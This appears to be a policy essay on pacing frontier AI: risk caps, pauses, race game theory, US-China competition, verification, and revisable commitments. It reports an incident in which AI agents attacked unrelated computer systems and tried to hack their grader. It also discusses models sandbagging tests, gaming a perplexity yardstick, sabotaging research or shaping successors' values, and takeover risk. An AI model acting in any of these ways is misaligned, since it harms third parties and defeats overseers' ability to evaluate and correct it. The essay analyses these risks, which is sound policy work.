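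Governments could also make companies use older models for AI research. Under a nine-month lag, only models that finished training at least nine months ago could help build new ones. This would delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own aims. It would also slow companies most when AI is improving fastest, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have little reason to oppose it. Auditors would have to know which models a company uses and decide which of the models' tasks count as AI research.

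### A cap on monthly risk

These rules all limit something that is only loosely related to danger. The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit the risk itself, if a government can do this well. The government might allow each company no more than a 1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe in any month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk for a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

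A company with strong evidence of safety could then advance quickly. It would also have a reason to use safer but less efficient methods, or to withdraw a model it caught trying to influence its successor, whereas limits on computing power don't reward either choice.

If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every month, the most the cap allows, the chance of catastrophe over 17 months would be about 40 percent. The group accepts that this is enormously high, and points out that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It chose the cap because, in its worked example, going at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the US could not cut that below about 40 percent without losing its lead over China.

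The main weakness of the cap is that nobody can observe the risk directly, and existing outside assessments don't put a number on it. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. It is much easier to prove that a company used too many chips for research than to prove that an assessor was biased.

### How much safety research a cap would need

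Gan's model is an attempt to work out whether a government could promise to keep risk below a cap and also finish by a deadline. It covers the period from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all intellectual work. At full speed this takes 18 months. The hazard at any moment is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

where S is the amount of safety knowledge. Every increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

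With no safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, a rate at which catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. Gan sets the cap at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month each. This hazard without safety knowledge is 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times.

In the model, companies normally spend 5 percent of their computing power on safety research, and each month of this research reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent. Spending all their computing power on safety makes the research only 2.7 times as fast, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Halving the hazard then takes 2.9 months, so 5.8 halvings take 17.2 months.

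Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the government can delay it by 12 more before a rival might catch up, which gives it 30 months in total. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings take more than 34 months, so the government cannot keep both promises under any policy. Keeping both could be possible only if research is at least 57 percent as productive as assumed.

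Even that is optimistic, because a company that puts everything into safety can't develop the final model. Gan therefore has the company do only safety research for a year. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so the company has four times as much after that year. It can then repeat its original development path, a year late, with 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 percent, and use the rest for safety.

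This plan meets both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At exactly 69 percent, it leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan can neither find a plan that works nor show that none exists.

Under this plan, customers get no AI services for 30 months. This loses only 13 percent of the services' total value over five years, because the model assumes that AI services become far more valuable towards the end of that period. If the government could be sure that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes, a plan with seven and a half months of pure safety research would lose 4.1 percent and also leave a risk of 8 percent.

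All these results depend on judgements. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent and the year of possible delay from the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, so Gan chose a productivity at which a year's delay cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent, to match the project's guess about the effect of a cap. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent and the cap stayed the same, the final hazard would be only about four times the cap, and six months of safety research at the same productivity would be enough.

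The plan also depends on early lessons staying useful. If half of what researchers learned went out of date as models improved, safety research would have to be more productive than Gan assumes. Keeping to the cap wouldn't by itself make people safe, because a company that stayed exactly at the cap for 30 months would run a 77 percent risk. The plan's risk is 8 percent because the company would stay well below the cap for most of that time.

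Regulators shouldn't rely on the 8 percent figure, but they can use the model to decide what to measure. They can't honestly promise both a cap and a deadline without some evidence that safety research reduces risk at a certain minimum rate.

### When to slow down

Like Bostrom, the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most useful late, when AI can help with the research. In Gan's scenario, however, pausing early is usually best. At full speed, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so waiting at the start adds little risk, and everything researchers learn protects people during the dangerous period. A 12-month pause at the start, with the company moving its capability research to safety, cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent.

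Gan also tested the argument for a later pause. If safety research triples in productivity as models improve, pausing at once is still best. If half of the early knowledge also goes out of date, the best time to start is a little over nine months in, but the later pause lowers the risk only slightly, to 27 percent compared with 30 percent for the early one. The case for pausing late therefore depends on early lessons losing much of their value, as well as on better research tools.

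The choice of rule matters most if safety research achieves nothing. Minimum shares of computing power would then raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because companies would spend longer with dangerous models. A lag on research models would raise it by 16.8 points, because it slows development most near the end. A year's pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and companies later get through the most dangerous stage faster. This result holds only if a fast advance is no riskier than a slow one of the same size, which many people doubt.

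Gan compared the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Minimum shares lowered the risk by 15 to 71 points, and a pause with safety research lowered it by 21 to 68. A risk cap lowered the risk by as much as 74 points under some assumptions but raised it by as much as 24 under others. For a lag, the largest fall was 36 points and the largest rise was 12. A government that knows little about safety research therefore has good reason to start with rules that move computing power to safety early, even if a risk cap might eventually do better.

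Minimum shares fix how long development takes but let the risk vary with how well safety research goes, while a cap fixes the risk and lets the delay vary. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the cap would delay development by 25 months instead of 12. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the delay would be 52 months.

### An adaptive speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo favour an adjustable cap on scaling up for cases where the regulator may know less about a technology than the company developing it. For example, the regulator might let the company double the computing power behind its strongest model every six months, then allow no increase after a failed safety test.

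The regulator sets the limit at the pace it would choose for scaling up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. No policy can guarantee a better result than this, because the company may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. If the company wants to go faster, the limit holds it to the regulator's pace, and society gets the result the regulator planned. If the company chooses to go more slowly, society does at least as well. This is because the company gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, so any reason for the company to be cautious is an even stronger reason for society to be.

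Koh and Sanguanmoo call the limit robust because the regulator doesn't have to find out what the company knows or exactly how its interests differ from everyone else's.

They also prove that the limit is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never has a reason to abandon it for another policy later. Suppose the regulator also paid the company for scaling all the way up to the limit. That policy could offer the same guarantee at the start, but the regulator would later do better to cancel the payments, because without them a company that had discovered a danger would be more willing to stop early. A plain limit has no payments to cancel, and a regulator that changes it in response to evidence is following the original plan.

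The proofs assume that the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is at least as eager to go ahead as society is. If heavy legal liability made a company too timid, a speed limit wouldn't help. The regulator also has to be able to measure scale, enforce a hard limit and say how it values good and bad outcomes. The model includes only one company and treats scaling up as irreversible. With several companies, one that holds back because of something it has learned may lose its place to another that hasn't learned it. The time-consistency result also applies only to a regulator who cares about society. A minister who needs good economic news before an election might still raise the limit.

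The table compares what officials would have to observe under each instrument.

| Instrument | What officials must observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition until safety is shown | Large collections of AI chips, research into algorithms and any evidence of safety | Nobody has agreed what evidence would be enough |
| Temporary pause | Whether any chips are training or improving models | Large-scale safety research may stop too |
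| Cap on monthly risk | The risk itself, through assessors' estimates | The estimates are judgements, and companies will try to influence them |
| Minimum shares of computing power | How companies use their chips and what safety research they publish | Much research serves both safety and capability |
| Lag on research models | Which models help with AI research | It causes most delay when models are most dangerous |
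| Adaptive speed limit | How far a company has scaled up, and new evidence of harm | It needs a good measure of scale |

### Proposals and actions from September to December 2026

Amodei saw little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023. Models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to make later ones safe seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his September essay, he gave two reasons for changing his mind.

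One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well.

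He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees, that companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and a pace, and that democracies then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Amodei went further on 30 November and outlined legislation. Besides embedded evaluators, the outline includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader measures to pace development. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in its own capability research. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research continues.

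These steps would probably gain very little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model and found that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is short because a company can continue its research with its previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is well short of the year or two that Amodei wants.

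Anthropic's critics draw different conclusions from this. Häggström decided his comparison had been too generous and that Amodei was really offering to slow from 90 km/h to 85. Lifland considers the essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the US could without losing.

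The best defence of the 14-day wait is as an experiment that a law could later extend. It gives Anthropic practice and may make it easier to ask other companies for something similar. But it is useful as a precedent only if longer waits follow.

OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI had earlier argued in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic processes, not any one company, should decide the pace of AI.

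Limiting the ability of AI models requires a way to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a model that predicts better has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is attractive because it's a single number that doesn't depend on choosing a set of test questions.

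Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but he criticised the yardstick in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

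In *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz says he likes perplexity as one of several measures. The AI Futures Project suggests an index that combines many tests, some secret so that companies can't train for them. Companies might also train models to do badly on purpose, but auditors could check for this by training a model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears. Using several measures would make cheating harder, although companies and regulators would have to agree on what to do when the measures give different results.

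Substantial pacing still looks unlikely. Forecasters at the Swift Centre gave a 19 percent chance that deliberate pacing of any kind will delay by at least a year the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts (*Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*).

### How a pause can fail

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. These harms have five main causes, and supporters of a pause have better answers to some than to others.

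If a pause in AI development comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one when they need it. If it lasts too long, they remain exposed to dangers that better AI could have reduced. A short pause could also turn into a permanent ban without anyone choosing one. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. This could happen even among patient people, because those in charge at each new deadline may be healthy enough to prefer another delay.

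The AI Futures Project replies that waiting for the right moment is also risky, because AI may pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that it can fully automate programming. Its members disagree about whether strict pacing would be good today, but all favour trying a moderate form now so that officials can learn how to do it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, also want governments to prepare early, but they think governments can make AI safer without slowing it much. They would build up the government's ability to regulate and avoid heavy rules until the need is clear. This approach has little downside if danger develops gradually, but if danger develops quickly, even well-trained regulators may not have time to act.

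Slowing AI development through regulation or a pause may drive it into secret or to countries that take less care. If the rules exempt national security, work may move from companies to the military, where there would be less public oversight, more emphasis on destructive uses and a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup. Countries that agree to pause may cheat or accuse each other of cheating, which could cause a conflict.

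Supporters answer that a pause in the US would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods. They add that the US could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. The way to avoid the problem of military exemptions is not to grant them. Bostrom thinks an international agreement that covers every new frontier system and includes effective inspections could avoid some of these dangers. But governments may be least willing to accept inspections of military projects.

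A pause may create an overhang, in which chips and algorithms keep improving while companies hold back their models. When the pause ends, AI could advance much faster than it otherwise would have, and society would have had no practice with the models in between. If the pause lasted long enough, people might be able to build dangerous systems on ordinary computers, which no government could control.

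The AI Futures Project takes the overhang seriously, especially for international agreements that leave many chips unused. It has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard in case such an agreement collapses. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would limit the overhang directly by covering chips and algorithms as well as models, but it would need much more enforcement. Ending the pause gradually would also help, since an adaptive speed limit could stop companies from using all their new computing power at once.

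Badly written rules could slow useful products with paperwork without reducing the real risks. Strong enforcement could be worse, because a government might use the same powers to control its citizens. Supporters of pacing can reply that it requires auditors in a few large companies, not surveillance of the public. This is a good answer while only a few companies can train the most advanced models, but it gets weaker as the necessary computing power becomes cheaper, which is also when a long pause would need the most enforcement.

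Campaigns to slow AI development could cause a political backlash. If campaigners warn of disaster and none comes, people may ignore later warnings. A campaign may also convince governments that AI is a strategic prize and so intensify the race to develop it. Some campaigners may turn to violence, and AI companies may unite to play down the risks and marginalise safety researchers. If a pause caused a recession, people might start to see the world as a fight over limited resources.

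Letting companies keep selling access to existing models would reduce the economic harm of a pause. Bostrom also accepts that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could lead to more money for safety research and better preparation. But supporters cannot fully guard against a backlash, because the public's reaction depends only partly on their actions.

The type of pause affects how serious these problems are. Bostrom is most favourable to a leading company using some of its lead for extra safety work, because this needs no new regulator and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. With leads of only a few months, such a pause would be short. A government moratorium could last longer, and an international one longer still, but both would bring more of the dangers on his list.

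## Deciding what to do when rivals may not wait

While a developer waits for better evidence, a competitor may deploy. Take the company that was choosing whether to deploy an AI system it couldn't withdraw. With no rivals, deploying at once was worth 10, and waiting for a test that catches half of the bad cases was worth 33. Now suppose that if the company waits, there is an 80 percent chance that a rival deploys a similar system immediately.

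### Who receives the gain

Suppose also that the first to deploy takes all the gain, while everyone suffers the harm. If the rival goes first, the company gets nothing from a good system and still loses 200 from a bad one, so its expected value is −0.3 × 200 = −60. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × (−60) + 0.2 × 33 = −41.4 to the company, while deploying at once is worth 10, so it deploys.

For the world as a whole, deployment is worth 10 whichever of them does it, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 33 = 14.6, and the company should wait. Both calculations include the same danger. They differ by 56, the expected gain that goes to the rival (0.8 × 0.7 × 100).

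The company does better to deploy at once whenever the chance that a rival goes first is above about 25 percent. With many rivals, that chance can be high even if each one is fairly patient. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading AI companies in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China. If 12 rivals each had an independent one-in-eight chance of deploying at once, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 80 percent.

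Someone who cares about the whole world may also have a reason to race, if the rival is less careful and deploying first would stop the rival. In this example, if the chance that the rival's system is bad rises from 30 to just 32 percent, the world does better if the company deploys at once. Nobody can measure the safety of a competitor's system that precisely, and every company would like to believe that its own is safer.

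### Why a bigger disaster may not slow the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns this problem into a general model. Two countries are racing to deploy advanced AI, and the first to do so pays an investment cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize V, of which the leader keeps a share 1 − S and the follower gets S. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each country D. Their expected payoffs are

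Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A country deploys once leading is better than following. The disaster term is the same on both lines, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other, which leaves

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

The size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect when the countries deploy. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. Only striking then risks the harm of war, so the worse a war would be, the more it deters countries from striking.

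Suppose π is 70 percent, D is 200, I is 7 and the winner takes everything, so S is 0. The countries race as soon as the prize is worth more than 10. A leader that counted its own expected losses would need a prize of about 96 to break even, and the two countries together would need about 181, because both suffer the disaster. If D rises to 2,000, the leader's break-even point rises to 867, but the countries still race once the prize is worth more than 10. Tan calls the range of prizes between these two points the "suicide region", and it gets wider as the disaster gets worse.

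The disaster doesn't affect the decision to race because both countries suffer it equally. Separately, "winner takes all" makes the threshold for racing as low as possible. If the follower received 40 percent of the prize, the countries would race only once the prize was worth more than 50. If they split it equally, neither would want to take on the burden of going first.

Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. One is private liability, under which the leader deposits money before deploying and can lose it. Only the leader faces this loss, so it doesn't cancel out. A liability of twice D, or 400 in the example, raises the racing threshold to 181, the level that is best for both countries together. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin and thinks liability is more useful for disasters that people would survive. Even a partial deposit would raise the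 threshold, though.

The deposit might not have to be that large. In Tan's equations, the leader loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, but in the scheme Tan describes, the leader loses it for any deployment without a safety certificate. A guaranteed loss of 120 deters a leader as much as a 30 percent chance of losing 400. But a government that expects the winner to dominate the world might willingly give up either amount.

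The other remedy is to share the prize. One way to do this is a windfall clause, a promise to distribute extraordinary profits from AI. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 47 percent of the prize. The required share gets closer to half as the disaster gets worse.

Tan recommends setting the share too high rather than too low, arguing that society can recover the benefits it loses through delay. Society can recover lost money, but it can't bring back people who die waiting for a cure.

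In the model, when each country thinks its own system is safer, the countries most afraid of a disaster have the strongest reason to hurry. This is because the advantage of leading then includes D multiplied by the perceived difference in safety. If a country believes its system is five percentage points safer than its rival's and D is 200, this term is worth 10. That is more than the investment cost, so the country would deploy even if the prize were worthless.

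### When high risk makes restraint stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. A country loses 1 by building them, but if it alone has them, it can take 2 from its opponent. Each country does better by building, whether or not the other builds, but if both build, each loses 1 and gains nothing.

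In the model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose between normal development and racing, which is faster but neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop advanced AI first. If either country races, both suffer a shared loss. The table uses invented numbers. Coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that races alone has a 70 percent chance of coming first.

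| Outcome for a country | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It races alone | 66 | 46 |
| It holds back alone | 34 | 14 |
| Both countries race | 50 | 30 |

When the shared loss is 10, racing is better whatever the other country does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When it is 30, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. The change comes at 16, which is what a country gains by racing against a restrained rival, before subtracting the shared loss. But mutual racing is still stable at 30, because a country that expects its rival to race should race too.

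Whether a country should hold back then depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same. With a shared cost of 30, it should hold back if it puts that chance at 53 percent or more, while with a shared cost of 160, 10 percent is enough. A larger disaster therefore encourages restraint by reducing how much trust each side needs.

The two models differ on whether both sides can prevent the disaster by holding back. In Abraham and colleagues' model they can, because neither country bears the shared cost if both hold back. Tan assumes that someone will deploy and that the risk is the same whoever does. If we apply that assumption to the table by making the rival certain to race, racing is better by 16 whether the shared cost is 10, 30 or 3,000. The shared cost cancels out, as the risk does in Tan's model, so both models lead to the same response to a rival who will race regardless.

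Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before a race starts, whereas in a race already under way, the opponent will accelerate by default. But countries can change course during a race if each can see and respond to what the other does. Abraham and colleagues assume that careful development has no catastrophic risk, which is too optimistic. If it has some, only the extra risk from racing is a reason for restraint.

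Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race in which two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. The danger depends on how far the leading firm's AI has moved ahead of safety knowledge, so a leader that pauses lowers the risk for both firms. The firms race when the risk is low, but racing forever isn't stable when the risk is high, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

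In between, both racing and pacing are stable. In one numerical example Fudenberg and Koh give for this range, two evenly matched firms each earn about 16 percent more by pacing together than by racing. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had kept racing too.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can improve its models internally for months before anyone notices, it can build a lead that its rival can't quickly erase. So in the middle range, pacing works only if others discover this work soon enough.

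Tan expects a serious accident short of catastrophe to change little, because it would only raise people's estimates of D. In the other models, an accident that convinced both sides of the danger could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a situation where restraint is possible. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, also argues that a ban on superintelligence can serve a country's own interests under certain conditions, but treats whether those conditions hold now as a separate question.

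### How far ahead the United States is

Most Western estimates put the best American models six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. In September, Volz and Metz (2026) estimated the lead at around six months in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*. In November, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had fallen to about 3 percent, the lowest on record. The newspaper is state-owned, but its figure could be consistent with the Western estimates, since a model six months behind may score only slightly lower on many tests.

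The gap in computing power is much larger. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much as China.

The US government is trying to widen the gap. Chinese companies can use advanced American chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A rule introduced in November targets this remote access.

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) describes export controls as one of several pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. It is too early to know how strictly officials will enforce the rule or how quickly Chinese chips will replace the ones that companies can no longer rent.

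### How willing the two governments are to cooperate

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk, but they have agreed on very little. After a summit in Washington in September, they announced a channel for handling incidents involving AI. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

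Later in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should take part in major military decisions involving AI. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side explained how this would work. None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI. They are still useful, because governments that can't warn each other about an accident are unlikely to trust each other's promises about training runs.

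Company leaders sound more willing. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all supported pacing after Amodei called for it in September. But they can support it without giving anything up until someone asks them to slow down.

### Spending a lead on caution

Amodei wants companies to pace development without giving up the American lead. In the example at the start of this section, waiting makes sense if the chance that a rival goes first is below about 25 percent. If the test takes six months, a lead of six to nine months over Chinese companies might keep the chance that one of them goes first that low. But another American company could overtake one that pauses that long, so the plan needs at least a domestic agreement.

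A lead also shrinks when a country uses it to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down lets its rival catch up, and then the two continue together. A government that is never willing to let its rival catch up can pause only briefly, unless it keeps widening its lead by other means, such as chip controls.

That makes the lead itself dangerous. Tan warns that a country that learns its rival is close to deploying may release an unsafe system in self-defence. And if the lead becomes overwhelming, the country or company that holds it could gain lasting power over everyone else. Nobody could force it to be cautious or share the gains, so the rest of the world would have to rely on its good intentions.

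### Verified limits

With verification, restraint depends less on trust. In the table with a shared cost of 10, a country that secretly races against a restrained rival gets 66 instead of 60. If inspectors caught it early enough for the rival to start racing too, it would get only 50. Cheating therefore has a lower expected payoff than restraint if the chance of being caught this early is above 37.5 percent, so inspections can deter cheating even if they miss some of it.

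A treaty with poor inspections may be worse than no treaty. A country that holds back while its rival secretly races gets 34, compared with 50 if both race openly. But good inspections may require showing inspectors commercial and military secrets that a rival would want.

Tan thinks monitoring works best early. If it shows that a rival is years away from deploying, the leader can concentrate on safety. Near the end, information about a rival's progress can set off a final sprint, so Tan would combine monitoring with sharing the prize.

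*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could and couldn't verify. Governments should start work on verification before they agree on any limit on AI, because inspectors need time to develop and test their methods.

### Building together

A joint project would remove the race between its members, who would no longer have to guess what the others were doing. In the first example, the world would get the full 33 from waiting instead of 14.6.

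The main danger of a single project is concentrated power, because no competitor could expose its mistakes or resist its leaders. If a permanent seizure of power counts as a loss of 200, the improvement of 18.4 disappears once the project raises the chance of a seizure by about nine percentage points. Dividing control among several governments, as MacAskill suggests, would reduce this risk but could also slow urgent decisions, including a decision to stop.

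Limiting a joint project to democracies could make China race harder. But if China joined, every member would have to worry that another might copy the model and leave, using it as a shortcut to compete with the project. The members would therefore need strict control over the model's weights from the first day.

### Sharing the benefits

Countries could also keep separate projects and promise to share what they gain. If whoever came second received 46 percent of the gain, the company in the first example would do slightly better to wait, even with an 80 percent chance that its rival deploys. Both of its choices would then have negative expected values, because it would bear all of the harm for about half of the gain. It would therefore prefer that nobody deployed an untested system, and would have good reason to support a ban.

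Benefit-sharing is difficult because countries aren't racing only for money. A government can share profits much more easily than a decisive military advantage. Sharing the technology itself might spread dangerous abilities or strengthen a dictatorship. The loser also has to believe that the winner will share, even though the winner may by then be too powerful for any court to force it to. Benefit-sharing is therefore most convincing when it starts early, with medicines and access to existing models, while each side still has something the other wants.

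### If nobody will wait

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND report by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposes that the United States make its AI systems more resilient, prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, and keep as many long-term options as possible. This strategy does not aim to win the AI race or to slow it, and much of it would be worth doing whatever China decides. The strategy would help against an attack or a sudden military crisis, but it offers much less protection if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, because that disaster would reach everyone.

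With a lead of months and no tested inspection system, the United States can't safely rely on any one of these plans. Its most sensible course is to use the lead to negotiate and test inspections while defences improve and the first benefits are shared. Trying to turn the lead into permanent dominance would give China its strongest reason to race.

### Who should set the pace

Companies in a race know the most about it, but they also have some of the worst incentives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere, but objects that Anthropic is winning the race, was preparing to sell shares to the public and would benefit from each of its proposals. He thinks it is a mistake to let the industry design its own rules.

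Karpf mainly criticizes Amodei's plan to have outside evaluators work inside AI companies, as supervisors do inside banks. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines. Evaluators invited by a company may depend on its goodwill. If they earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop Enron's fraud.

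Amodei does ask governments to require other leading companies to admit evaluators, so he isn't proposing permanent self-regulation. But Karpf's criticism matters even if voluntary pacing works. Fudenberg and Koh find that evaluators can help firms pace themselves by revealing hidden progress sooner. This works only if rivals believe the evaluators, and rivals have little reason to believe an evaluator the company can dismiss.

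The firms in that model also count only the profits they would lose in a disaster, so they may race at a level of risk that is acceptable to their shareholders but far too high for everyone else.

Governments can correct this, though they have conflicts of interest too. In the models by Tan and by Abraham and colleagues, the racers are countries, so handing the decision to a government ends the race between companies at home but not the race between countries. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that regulation will mainly protect the companies already ahead.

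A better arrangement would give these jobs to different people. Companies would have to disclose their progress, and a regulator would set the limits. The regulator would also hire the evaluators, so that no company could dismiss them, and pay them well from a levy on the industry. For limits that depend on a foreign rival, each country's inspectors would need enough access to check that the other was keeping to them.

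## Making commitments that can be revised

Rivals who agree to hold back have to believe each other's promises, and a promise that a company or government can drop whenever it likes won't restrain anyone. But a promise that can never be changed may make a mistake permanent, and people who make rules for advanced AI now are likely to get some of them wrong.

### Committing too early

A company can commit itself to building AI by agreeing to future purchases. On 2 November, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing (Euronews, *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO*, 2026). Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

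Anthropic's payments on its $895.4 billion in AI commitments run until 2045, and about $70 billion falls due within a year, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Nearly a quarter of the total is in contracts that depend on unmet conditions or include a right to terminate, but these account for only about $4 billion of the first year's payments. Many of Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can use less or leave at short notice, Kahn reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

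Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter. A year at that level would bring in $68 billion, which wouldn't cover the first year's payments, let alone salaries. The company told investors that it has to grow quickly to meet its commitments.

These contracts don't force Anthropic to train more dangerous models, because the same chips can run existing models or do safety research. Anthropic also raised more than $81 billion by selling shares, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), so it could probably afford a pause of some months. But the longer a pause lasts, the more the company needs the income from the models it is holding back. It could prepare by negotiating a right to buy less computing power if safety tests stop a release. Suppliers would charge for that right, but it might be the cheapest way to afford a long pause.

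Rules can also be set too early. In its first safety policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help as a trigger for stricter safeguards. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. By October 2024 it had concluded that the abilities it first described didn't call for those safeguards, so it made those abilities a trigger for further testing instead.

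Anthropic could correct this within 13 months because it needed nobody else's consent. A treaty is much harder to correct. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 refers repeatedly to "the Moon and other celestial bodies". In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill points out that this wording makes everything except the Moon look like an afterthought, although the other bodies in the solar system contain far more resources.

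A commitment to one set of values may be the hardest early commitment to reverse. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a public constitution, which describes how the model should think and behave. For now, the company can rewrite the constitution and train its next model on the new version. That would become much harder if AI systems ran the training, because a model still acting on the old version's values could train them into its successors.

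Values could also become fixed without sabotage. MacAskill wants AI advisers to push back on selfish requests, as a good human adviser would. Such advisers would be better than ones that flatter, but if most officials and voters relied on a few models with the same moral views, they might stop hearing good arguments against those views.

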